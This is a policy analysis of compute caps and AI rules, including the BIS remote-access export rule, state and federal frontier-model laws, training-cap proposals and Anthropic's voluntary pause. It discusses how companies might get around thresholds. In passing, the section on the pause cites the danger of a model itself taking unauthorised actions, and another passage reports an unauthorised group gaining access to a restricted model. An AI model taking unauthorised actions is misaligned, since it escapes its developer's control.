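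The rule also doesn't cover data centres in the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the rule restricts exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and installing a chip in Texas is none of these. A Chinese company that was refused 1,000 chips in Singapore could therefore try to rent 1,000 in Texas. It would get the same computing power, though American authorities could inspect the site and order the operator to hand over its records, which they can't easily do abroad.

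### Whose 12 million, and for how long

It is unclear whether the threshold applies to each covered company separately or to all of a data centre's covered customers together. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Lawyers have described the rule both ways. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* describes access for "a company", and Katten advises data centres to keep a total for each customer group. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) both refer to covered entities in the plural.

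The difference is large for a data centre with many small customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site. Each company has about 1.6 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. If the threshold applies to each company separately, the data centre could add a hundred more such customers without a licence, but if it applies to their total, the data centre needed a licence when it signed the eighth customer.

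The rule's purpose supports a limit for each company or group, because ten unrelated firms with 100 chips each can't train the model that one firm could train with 1,000. A combined limit for all of a data centre's covered customers is easier to enforce, since nobody has to prove that two customers are working together. It also fits the rule's structure somewhat better, because the licence requirement depends on what a data centre provides. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator will add up what it provides to all its covered customers. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on the threshold and how to calculate the total that counts towards it.

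Because TPP measures speed, the threshold also does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. In a year, 757 H100s can do as much training as 7,570 can in five weeks. Only the larger group needs a licence, even if the customer keeps the smaller one for five years and gets five times as much training compute from it.

There is a security argument for limiting computing speed, because a developer that waits a year for a result falls behind one that gets it in five weeks. A speed limit is also easier to apply in advance, since a supplier can ask how many chips a customer will have but can't know how long the customer will stay. Still, the rule slows a patient developer without limiting the total computing it can do.

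Part-time use is also hard to count. A customer that rents 1,500 H100s for 12 hours a day has 23.7 million TPP while using them and 11.9 million on average. The rule refers to "access", which suggests the higher figure counts. In a shared cloud, a customer that normally uses 100 chips might be able to use any of 5,000, and on a strict reading it has access to all of them. Morrison Foerster suggests operators consider keeping the chips for covered customers separate, which would at least make the number clear.

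### The threshold in three cases

The table shows whether three arrangements would need a licence under the 12 million TPP threshold. It assumes that the companies are Chinese, the data centres are outside the United States and all the chips are H100s.

| Arrangement | If the limit applies to each company | If it applies to each corporate group | If it applies to all covered customers |
|---|---|---|---|
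| Two subsidiaries of one parent rent 400 chips each at the same site | No | Yes | Yes |
| One company rents 700 chips at each of five unlinked sites with different owners | No | No | No |
| A company switches 2,000 recommender chips to training a language model at night | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two subsidiaries have 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. If BIS counted each company separately, a parent could multiply its allowance by registering subsidiaries, much as listed companies could before the Affiliates Rule. That would defeat the purpose of the limit, so a separate limit for each company is the least plausible reading.

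The parent might instead sell one of the subsidiaries. A sale to another Chinese owner, like Huawei's sale of Honor, would not take the subsidiary outside the rule, because either the subsidiary or its new parent would still have its headquarters in China. A sale to a friendly investor in Dubai might take it outside the rule if the subsidiary also moved its headquarters. BIS anticipated this, so the required customer checks cover control as well as ownership, but the licence requirement itself depends on headquarters and the ultimate parent. Holland & Knight concludes that BIS appears to read "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control. On that reading, exporters would again need evidence of control, which they rarely see.

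The company with five unlinked sites has 3,500 chips, or 55 million TPP, more than four times the threshold. Each data centre provides only 11.1 million TPP, so none needs a licence on that basis, and no operator has to tell the others about its customer. If the company used software to spread one training run over all five sites, they might become linked data centres, since digital links count. But an operator that saw only its own 700 chips would probably not know that the run was using other sites.

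An older restriction covers some of these sites. BIS now maintains that a licence is needed if a covered company is the exclusive or primary remote user of a data centre, using more than half of the centre's total computing power. If the customer uses 700 chips at one of the five sites and the site has 1,000, its share is 70 per cent and the operator's supplier needs a licence. If the site has 2,000 chips, the share is 35 per cent and the restriction does not apply. A company that spreads its demand can therefore avoid the restriction more easily by using large data centres with many other customers. BIS can still intervene if it discovers the arrangement, because the new rule lets it notify particular companies that they need a licence for specified goods.

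The exemption covers the 2,000 recommender chips, which represent 31.7 million TPP, only while the customer uses them exclusively for recommendations. Training a language model on them for even one night would end that exclusive use, so the data centre would need BIS's authorisation first. Training without it would be a clear breach, but hard to detect. If they ran for eight hours a night at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 nights, almost as many as a group of chips just under the threshold could perform by running day and night.

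An inventory would find all 2,000 chips in place. Power and network readings might reveal a training run, but recommender systems also need training, and a company has good reason to train them at night, when fewer people use its service. Only the operator's logs or an examination of the software would show which kind of model was being trained. A customer could also switch just 700 chips and argue that their 11.1 million TPP is below the threshold. The argument should fail if the exemption requires all the computing power to be for recommendations, because the other 1,300 chips would then count too.

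### Whether BIS may regulate a service

The main legal objection is that renting out computing power is a service, but Congress gave BIS power over the movement of goods, software and technology. When a customer in Shanghai logs in to a computer in Singapore, no chip crosses a border. BIS had given the same advice, first in January 2009 and again in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

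BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it restrict access to controlled technology through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law. WilmerHale argues that BIS, in supporting the bill, apparently assumed it needed new authority. A court might give that some weight, although agencies also ask Congress to confirm powers they think they already have.

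BIS replies that it is controlling chips according to their end use, as it has long done with other goods. Before November, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. BIS calls the new rule a "logical extension" of that requirement, since a company that can't buy the chips could otherwise get the same computing power by renting them.

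This reasoning is strongest for new shipments. A supplier that sends 1,000 chips from California to Singapore is exporting goods, and BIS can restrict the export based on how the chips will be used. If the supplier knows that a Chinese company will rent them all, the licence requirement applies to the shipment and restricts the rental service only indirectly.

The case is harder to make for chips already installed abroad. BIS relies on its definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in end use as well as a change of hands. A data centre could answer that its end use has stayed the same, because it still rents out computing power and only the customer has changed. BIS would probably say that the customer is the real user. Both positions are reasonable, so this part of the rule seems more vulnerable to a lawsuit than the part on new shipments.

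The 90-day deadline for existing services is even weaker. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition a licence for those services would lift. If a data centre was lawfully renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese company on 18 November and changes nothing, there is no export and no change of use. This may explain the warning about future export restrictions, since BIS can refuse to license later shipments even if it can't forbid the existing service.

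BIS also reinterpreted an October 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It now says that this phrase always included cases where such a company was a data centre's primary remote user, and it advises companies that broke the restriction to report themselves. In ordinary English, a data centre built for one Chinese customer holds chips "for" that customer. But many companies had planned around BIS's published advice that providing computing power was not subject to the rules.

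BIS's conduct in 2025 also counts against the new interpretation. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS told suppliers that providing chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies was a warning sign of possible use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If such shipments had already needed a licence whenever the Chinese company was the main user, BIS would probably have said so prominently in the guidance. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before reporting themselves.

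Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act or the version of the AI OVERWATCH Act that covers remote access. A new law would not by itself establish that rentals in 2024 were unlawful.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The November rule formally rescinded an earlier attempt to cap computing power around the world. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to almost any country, with broad exemptions for eighteen close allies. Countries under an arms embargo would have remained largely closed to these exports. The rule allocated most other countries 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s.

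An exporter applying for a licence had to state the total TPP of the order for each country, so that BIS could count it against the allocation of the country where the chips were going. Chips in a Malaysian data centre would have counted against Malaysia's allocation whether the customers were Malaysian banks or Chinese developers, although a separate control on model weights would have restricted some of the training the centre could do for the Chinese developers. The November rule instead counts chips by the user's nationality and does not cap the number in Malaysia.

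The Diffusion Rule exempted small orders. Each customer could buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count towards the country's allocation. Ten newly founded companies could together have bought 17,000 H100s a year outside the allocation unless BIS showed that they were acting for one buyer. The November threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half as high. It applies to the computing power a data centre provides, so placing a new order each year doesn't reset it.

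Large cloud companies could apply for approval as national or universal validated end users. A national validated end user could build data centres in a particular country, subject to a separate limit for that country. A universal validated end user could build in many countries without using their allocations, but could put no more than 25 per cent of its total computing power outside the United States and a list of trusted allied countries, according to the text of the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile.

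The total included chips owned by the company "and all its subsidiary and parent entities". A group with 100,000 identical chips could therefore have at most 25,000 outside the trusted countries, and moving chips from one subsidiary to another would not change either number. This counted affiliates more strictly than anything BIS has clearly stated about the 12 million TPP threshold. But the total depended on ownership, so a group that sold 10,000 of its foreign chips to a bank and leased them back could apparently have kept using them without counting them.

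The group could also have raised its foreign limit by buying more chips at home. Another 20,000 in the United States would have brought its total to 120,000 and its foreign limit to 30,000. The government probably intended this, since it wanted companies to keep building in America.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months before it was rescinded. Because the rule was not enforced, no exporter used up an allocation, and there is no evidence of how companies would have responded to one. The rescission also removed the control on model weights.

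### One chip for China for every two at home

In January 2026, before the Diffusion Rule was repealed, BIS adopted a policy of reviewing license applications for some direct chip sales to China case by case. The chips must be below 21,000 TPP and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X, which is only 81 TPP below the limit. Applications for more powerful chips still face a presumption of refusal.

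The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires that the exports not take factory capacity away from similar or more advanced chips for American users, that the buyer have adequate security procedures, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips' performance.

The policy's cap on volume, at half of US sales, compares identical chips, so their TPP cancels out:

chips for China and Macau ≤ ½ × identical chips for US customers

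If Nvidia supplied 600,000 H200s to US customers, it could send 300,000 to China with the necessary licences. Selling newer chips in America would not raise that limit. As American customers replace the H200 with faster models, the cap could stop growing, and it would shrink if BIS counted only recent sales.

Companies can also move chips abroad after they have been counted in the American total. For example, a US cloud company could buy 100,000 H200s, which would allow 50,000 more to go to China, and then move its own 100,000 to a subsidiary in Malaysia. American users would no longer have the chips that justified the sales to China. To prevent this, BIS would have to subtract chips that later leave the country, which it could do by comparing the monthly reports for the five countries with domestic sales.

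BIS applies the January cap and the November threshold separately. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. If all were H200s, they would total 13.9 billion TPP, more than 1,100 times the amount at which renting requires a licence. A Chinese company with a licence to install 10,000 H200s in Shanghai could rent another 757 in Singapore without one, and neither rule would count all 10,757 chips.

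## Limits on training and model access: exempt developers and users

AI laws need a rule for counting transfers of models as well as chips, because limits on chips don't determine who is responsible for a model trained on them. For example, a university can train a model and give it to a company, the company can have a subsidiary train it further, and a defence ministry can take a copy of the weights.

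Most of these laws don't limit how much capability may exist. They set a threshold, often an amount of training compute, and a developer that crosses it must publish safety plans, report incidents or run tests. It may then train a model ten times as large. A developer has a reason to move part of the work elsewhere, because doing so can let it avoid these duties.

### Military and research use in the EU AI Act

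The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but the Act sets no maximum size.

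The EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose rather than on who supplies or uses it, so it covers a private contractor's targeting software but not everything a defence ministry runs.

Under the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, the Act applies if someone uses an excluded system for civilian, humanitarian or policing purposes, even temporarily, and the user must ensure that the system complies. If an army lent its surveillance software to the police for a football tournament, the police would have to ensure that the software complied for those weeks. Submarine fuel similarly returns to safeguards, but nobody keeps accounts of military software as the IAEA does of uranium.

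The military exclusion covers AI systems, but the compute threshold applies to the general-purpose models inside them. A company that sells one model to both an army and the public therefore still has duties for that model. A state laboratory that trained a model only for its own armed forces would probably have none, because the duties apply only to models placed on the EU market.

The Act also excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. If a university trains a large model for experiments and a partner later sells it, the exclusion ends, and the training operations already performed count towards the threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

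### Affiliates in California

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any fine-tuning or other material changes the developer makes later. A company that trains a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it with another 0.2 × 10²⁶ crosses the threshold during fine-tuning.

The law gives all developers above the compute threshold some duties, such as publishing a report when they deploy a new model. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Affiliation means direct or indirect control, so a group can't avoid these duties by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary with no sales.

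SB 53 does not clearly add up affiliates' computing in the same way. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing on a model to pass the threshold. If two sister companies each put 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations into one model, the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold, but on a literal reading neither company's share does. A court might treat the two as one developer, or find that their parent started the training and intended to use the whole amount. Extending the affiliate clause to computing would remove the doubt.

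Governments get a narrower exemption. A developer needn't consider catastrophic risks from the federal government's lawful activity, but a company that sells a model to the Pentagon still has duties for that model. Giving an outside body access to a model mainly to develop or evaluate it also doesn't count as deployment, so a company can let government testers examine an unreleased model before it publishes a report.

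### Universities and the sale of a model in New York

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model, including the right to resell it, and kept none for itself, the recipient took over the developer's duties under the act.

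This is a strict test of title. A developer that sold its model but kept a licence to use it would remain responsible, so an arrangement like the one for Iran's heavy water in Oman would not have worked here. But the university exemption could leave a gap. Suppose a university trains a model for research and transfers it to a company, but keeps the right to use it in teaching. The company doesn't take over the duties, because the university has kept a right, and the university may still be exempt. There might then be nobody responsible, unless the company already qualified because of other models it had trained.

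Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amendments also rewrote the definitions that contained the university and transfer clauses, so a developer would have to check the amended wording before relying on either clause.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Congress may replace these state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft whose rules for frontier models closely follow those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Companies that only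 use other firms' models would have the lightest duties.

Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says it ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office. A developer would find it harder to avoid a spending test by handing over a half-trained model, because it has already spent the money. Splitting the spending among several companies would be an easier way to avoid the test, unless the law adds their spending together. The bill defines "affiliate", which suggests that its drafters had groups of companies in mind.

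Under the U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whether a company has reduced risk enough depends on how the model's expected benefits compare with its catastrophic risk. The definition refers to models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". A contractor that sells a model to the army is engaged in commerce, but a model that the army trained and used itself might not be covered. However, American courts have often read "commerce" broadly.

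The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, puts the civil penalty at up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Such an order could stop a particular model but would not set a numerical cap.

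LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that representatives introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 and that the House referred it to two committees. Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the floor in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House and Senate with Democratic majorities.

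### Caps on training

Proposals for international agreements go further and would ban training above a certain size. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller ones down to 10²². Post-training, the work that adapts a model after its main run, would have a separate cap of 10²³ operations. By the earlier figures for Nvidia's H100, 750 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 39 days.

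The institute's argument gives no grounds for exempting state projects. The institute fears that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and a defence ministry would know no better than a company. The draft agreement therefore limits governments' own work and requires them to police companies. Covering government work makes verification harder, because states would have to account for chips they would prefer to hide. The agreement is partly meant to spare the parties from having to trust each other on this point.

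Another group of proposals would exempt one project and cap everyone else. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international body, MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, including at national and military laboratories. Companies could keep building narrower systems.

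MAGIC would be an exempt recipient without a sublimit, since the plan is to move the most advanced work there. Whether that reduces the danger depends on who can direct the project and who can take its results back to their own country. If a member state could copy the weights and fine-tune them for its armed forces, it would have a military capability it could not lawfully have trained on its own. If the weights never left the project and all members had to agree on each use, the exemption would be much less useful to any one state. The consortium would also have to be very secure, because a thief could get the best model in the world by breaking into just one place.

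*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the AI company's chief executive, suggested two ways to slow frontier development without a ban. One would limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. The other, which Amodei prefers because it rewards safety work, would block the training and deployment of new models until developers have matching safeguards.

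A cap on research computing would exempt computing used to serve customers. If a company could use only 30,000 of its 100,000 chips for research, it could label a large experiment as a trial of a new product, and an inspector would have to judge what the engineers were trying to learn. A rule that blocks training avoids the need to judge purpose, but someone must decide which models are large enough to need approval. Under Amodei's proposal, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release, so a developer could not avoid the rule by keeping a model for its own staff.

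The table separates the duties from the caps.

| Law or proposal | Threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Duties |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in group revenue | Duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Modelled on California's | Duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Substantial spending on AI research and development | Duties, with emergency orders against particular models |
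| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | 10²⁴ operations | Training banned |
| MAGIC | Any advanced AI outside the consortium | Training banned |

### Thirty days for the government

Limits on model access apply after training, when a developer decides who may use the model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, instructs US agencies to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners". Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

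The director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to qualify. The government also helps developers choose the trusted partners, though Mondaq notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. Under a separate provision, officials must make access easier, where appropriate, for federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

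These bodies are favoured recipients, but the order sets no cap from which they could be exempt. Developers may decline to take part, and the section on model access does not authorise mandatory licensing. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

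The order also does not specify what happens on the 31st day. The developer could end the government's access, or the government could become an ordinary customer. If the government kept its access and the developer postponed the release by three months, officials might have the model for four months before anyone else.

Testing and use also look alike. An agency that wants to know whether a model can break into a power company's network has to let it try against a realistic copy. An agency planning an operation might run the same exercise. The NSA does both kinds of work, and its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The order requires appropriate terms on use, confidentiality and insider risk. Terms that limited the NSA to evaluation would greatly reduce the concern, but outsiders can't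 check whether they do so while the framework is secret.

By May 2026, all five major American developers had also agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers often give evaluators versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that they can find out what the model can do, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Government testers may therefore have access to a more dangerous version than any paying customer does.

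Nine days after signing the order, the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which forced the company to suspend their distribution worldwide. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 19 days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes this as the first time the government had ordered an AI company to restrict access to one of its models. The FRONTIER Act would let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders, but they might still use export controls for other reasons.

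### Special terms for government customers

Developers' usage policies limit what ordinary customers may do with a model, and some make exceptions for governments. In 2024 Anthropic let selected US agencies use its Claude models for lawful foreign intelligence analysis, which its general policy restricted, but kept its bans on designing weapons and on domestic surveillance. A year later it offered national-security agencies separate models that were less likely to refuse work with classified material. Counting models by name would treat these as different products from the general Claude models, although they differ mainly in how Anthropic has adjusted them and who may use them.

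The Pentagon wanted broader terms. In March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the government would phase out its use of Anthropic's tools over six months. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in May.

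The dispute shows how weak a contractual limit can be when the customer is a government. Anthropic could refuse to sell, but the government could punish it for refusing and buy from a competitor, so a single developer's refusal mainly determines whose model the Pentagon uses. If all developers kept the same restriction, the Pentagon would have to accept it or build its own model.

### Restricted releases

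A developer can also give a model to a chosen group of companies before releasing it to the public. Anthropic did this with Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting serious software flaws. According to Mondaq, Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and expanded it to about 200 on 2 June. The early access was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had the same tool.

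The number of approved organisations is a poor measure of access, because a bank with 50,000 employees and a small charity each count as one. The list also does not guarantee that only its members use the model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of Anthropic, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day the company announced it. That was closer to diversion than reassignment, and a limit on the number of approved organisations could not have prevented it.

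Mythos 5 and Fable 5 run on the same underlying model, but Fable is the version for general access. They would count as one model under a rule based on weights, but as two releases, with different users and safeguards, under a rule based on releases. The release matters more for misuse, because safeguards can stop a customer from using an ability that the weights contain. But a thief who copied the weights could probably train the safeguards away, so the weights matter more for theft.

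### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary limits. They cover different activities, though newspapers mostly treated them as one pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents them as first steps towards the law he proposes.

| Step | What it restricts | What it leaves open | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
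| Pause on general release | New frontier models for the public | Existing models, and releases that are not general | Until misuse classifiers improve |
| Limited internal deployment | Employees' use of one frontier model | Testing and limited use | While Anthropic strengthened its controls |
| Delay in pretraining | The main training run of the next model | Use of current models | At least six weeks, until January |
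| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model to make later models more capable | Alignment, security and safety research | 14 days |

The first of these is the limit on access. In the words Johnson quotes, Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". The sentence does not mention selected partners or governments. "General release" ordinarily means release to the public, not to 200 chosen organisations, so Anthropic could give a new Mythos to its partners without breaking its word. It could also give the model to the NSA under the June order. The pause would then lengthen the time in which only the government and a few companies could use the model.

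The reason for the pause supports this narrow reading. Anthropic is waiting for better misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. It trains the Fable 5 classifiers to sort cybersecurity work into four categories, from most clearly dangerous to most clearly benign. A company depends heavily on such filters when it has millions of unknown users, but with 200 known organisations it can also rely on contracts, identity checks and logs. Those measures don't help if the model itself takes unauthorised actions, which is the other danger Johnson cites to explain the delay.

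Customers keep the current models during the pause, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back "some model launches" but gave no dates in that passage, so outsiders can't easily measure how much access it has delayed.

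Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model". Because the delay applied only to full deployment, some employees could go on using the model. Internal use is valuable to an AI company even if no customer ever sees the model, since a strong model can write code and run experiments for the next one. During the 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it in research meant to make future models more capable.

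Alignment, security and safety work is exempt during the wait, but the boundary is hard to draw. If a safety team uses the new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions, the answer might make the older model both safer and better at its job. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself and that nobody appears to check which jobs used the new model. The criticism is fair based on the announced terms, but Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, what Johnson calls "employee-like access", so there are already outsiders in place who could examine the job records. Amodei's essay allows that an evaluator could judge where the line falls. The exemption would be much easier to trust if one did so and published the result.

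Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a law with a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. A longer wait would give teams a stronger reason to describe their work as safety research to qualify for the exemption, since it is harder to find other work for three months than for two weeks.

The delay in pretraining is even harder to verify. Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November schedule and that the company decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because in its stock-market filing of 26 October the company had already told investors of a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. That risk makes the filing better evidence than the essay, although the filing does not show when training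 will start.

### Whether to exempt governments

Supporters of an exemption say that governments have duties that other users do not. The June order's stated purpose is to get the best and most secure technology quickly to those who must confront threats. If attackers will soon have a model that finds software flaws, the agencies that protect hospitals and power stations need it first. Supporters also cite testing, because evaluators can't measure a danger if the model refuses the requests that would reveal it.

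The EU's legislators based the exemption on the EU treaties, which leave responsibility for national security with each member state. The AI Act's recitals also describe public international law as the more suitable framework for military AI. Amodei opposes a general halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". This strategic argument for keeping democratic countries ahead doesn't by itself require a government to exempt itself, but a government that accepted it would still be reluctant to cap its own laboratories while a rival's had no cap.

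Opponents reply that the exemption covers the most dangerous users. Access Now, a digital-rights group, objected to the AI Act's blanket exclusion for national security because governments could invoke it for the surveillance the Act was supposed to restrain. Those who fear loss of control argue that an uncontrollable model would be no safer if a ministry had trained it. Anthropic's objection is narrower. It sells to governments, but refused the Pentagon because it thinks current models should not do certain things for any customer.

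The case for exempting governments from limits on access is much stronger than the case for exempting them from limits on training. An agency can test a model, or use it to repair a hospital's software, without being allowed to train a larger one. Brief access under published terms would meet most of the need. A training cap that exempted governments would have the same weakness as the Soviet claim about naval tanks, because any government could take over a company's training run or hire the company to continue it.

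## Ways to count reassigned capabilities

The argument for counting reassigned items has three premises: a cap exists to limit a capability, reassignment leaves that capability intact, and the authority that moved the item can still direct it or recall it. If all three are true, the item should stay in the count, because otherwise the cap no longer limits the capability. Each premise is weaker for some transfers than for others, and there are practical objections to counting even when all three hold.

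### Testing the argument

A cap usually targets particular dangers, which an exempt use may not pose. A chip that reads medical scans, for example, does not help an army. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which allows for such exemptions. A technical body could authorise carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. With the body's oversight, some of this training could use more than 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which runs are generally banned.

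But a chip can change its purpose within minutes. According to Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Anthropic calls its computing power "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. Some purposes also overlap. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could require companies to devote set shares of their computing to outside customers and to safety research. As with Anthropic's 14-day wait, someone would have to decide which work qualified as safety research. So a low-risk use is a good reason to exempt a chip only while someone outside the exempt body can check what the chip is doing.

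Reassignment can also weaken a capability by dividing it, for example between data centres that are not linked. Moving chips to a separate network may do little harm if the cap is meant to limit the largest possible training run. It does more harm if the cap is meant to limit total computing, or if the two bodies take turns training the same model.

Whether the mover can recall the item depends on whom the cap binds. A government can recall an item it moves from its army to its navy because it commands both, but a company that sells chips to a defence agency cannot order them back. Under the 50 per cent ownership test, those chips would not count towards the company's cap either, because the company does not own the agency. Counting them would be fair only if the company still ran them or rented time on them. The government, however, can direct the agency and regulate the company, so a national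 cap should include both. In the training limits that Scher and colleagues draft, each state likewise promises to obey the limits itself and to prevent any entity in its jurisdiction from exceeding them.

Counting reassigned capabilities need not punish an honest reorganisation, because the holder's total grows only if it buys replacements. It is more likely to do so when a new rule counts chips that the holder moved years earlier, because the holder may suddenly exceed the cap. A timetable for reductions helps. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the 1991 settlement gave the Soviet Union 40 months to eliminate 467 extra tanks inside the treaty area, with at least 140 due in the first 16 months and 280 by the 28th.

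Some states may refuse to sign if their defence ministries' chips count toward the cap. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. Negotiators could offer such states a higher cap instead of an exemption, which would allow them more chips but keep all of them in the count. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies in most countries buy twice as many chips if their governments reached an arrangement with Washington, according to Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said these arrangements would align the countries' export controls and technology security with American efforts.

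### Secret holdings

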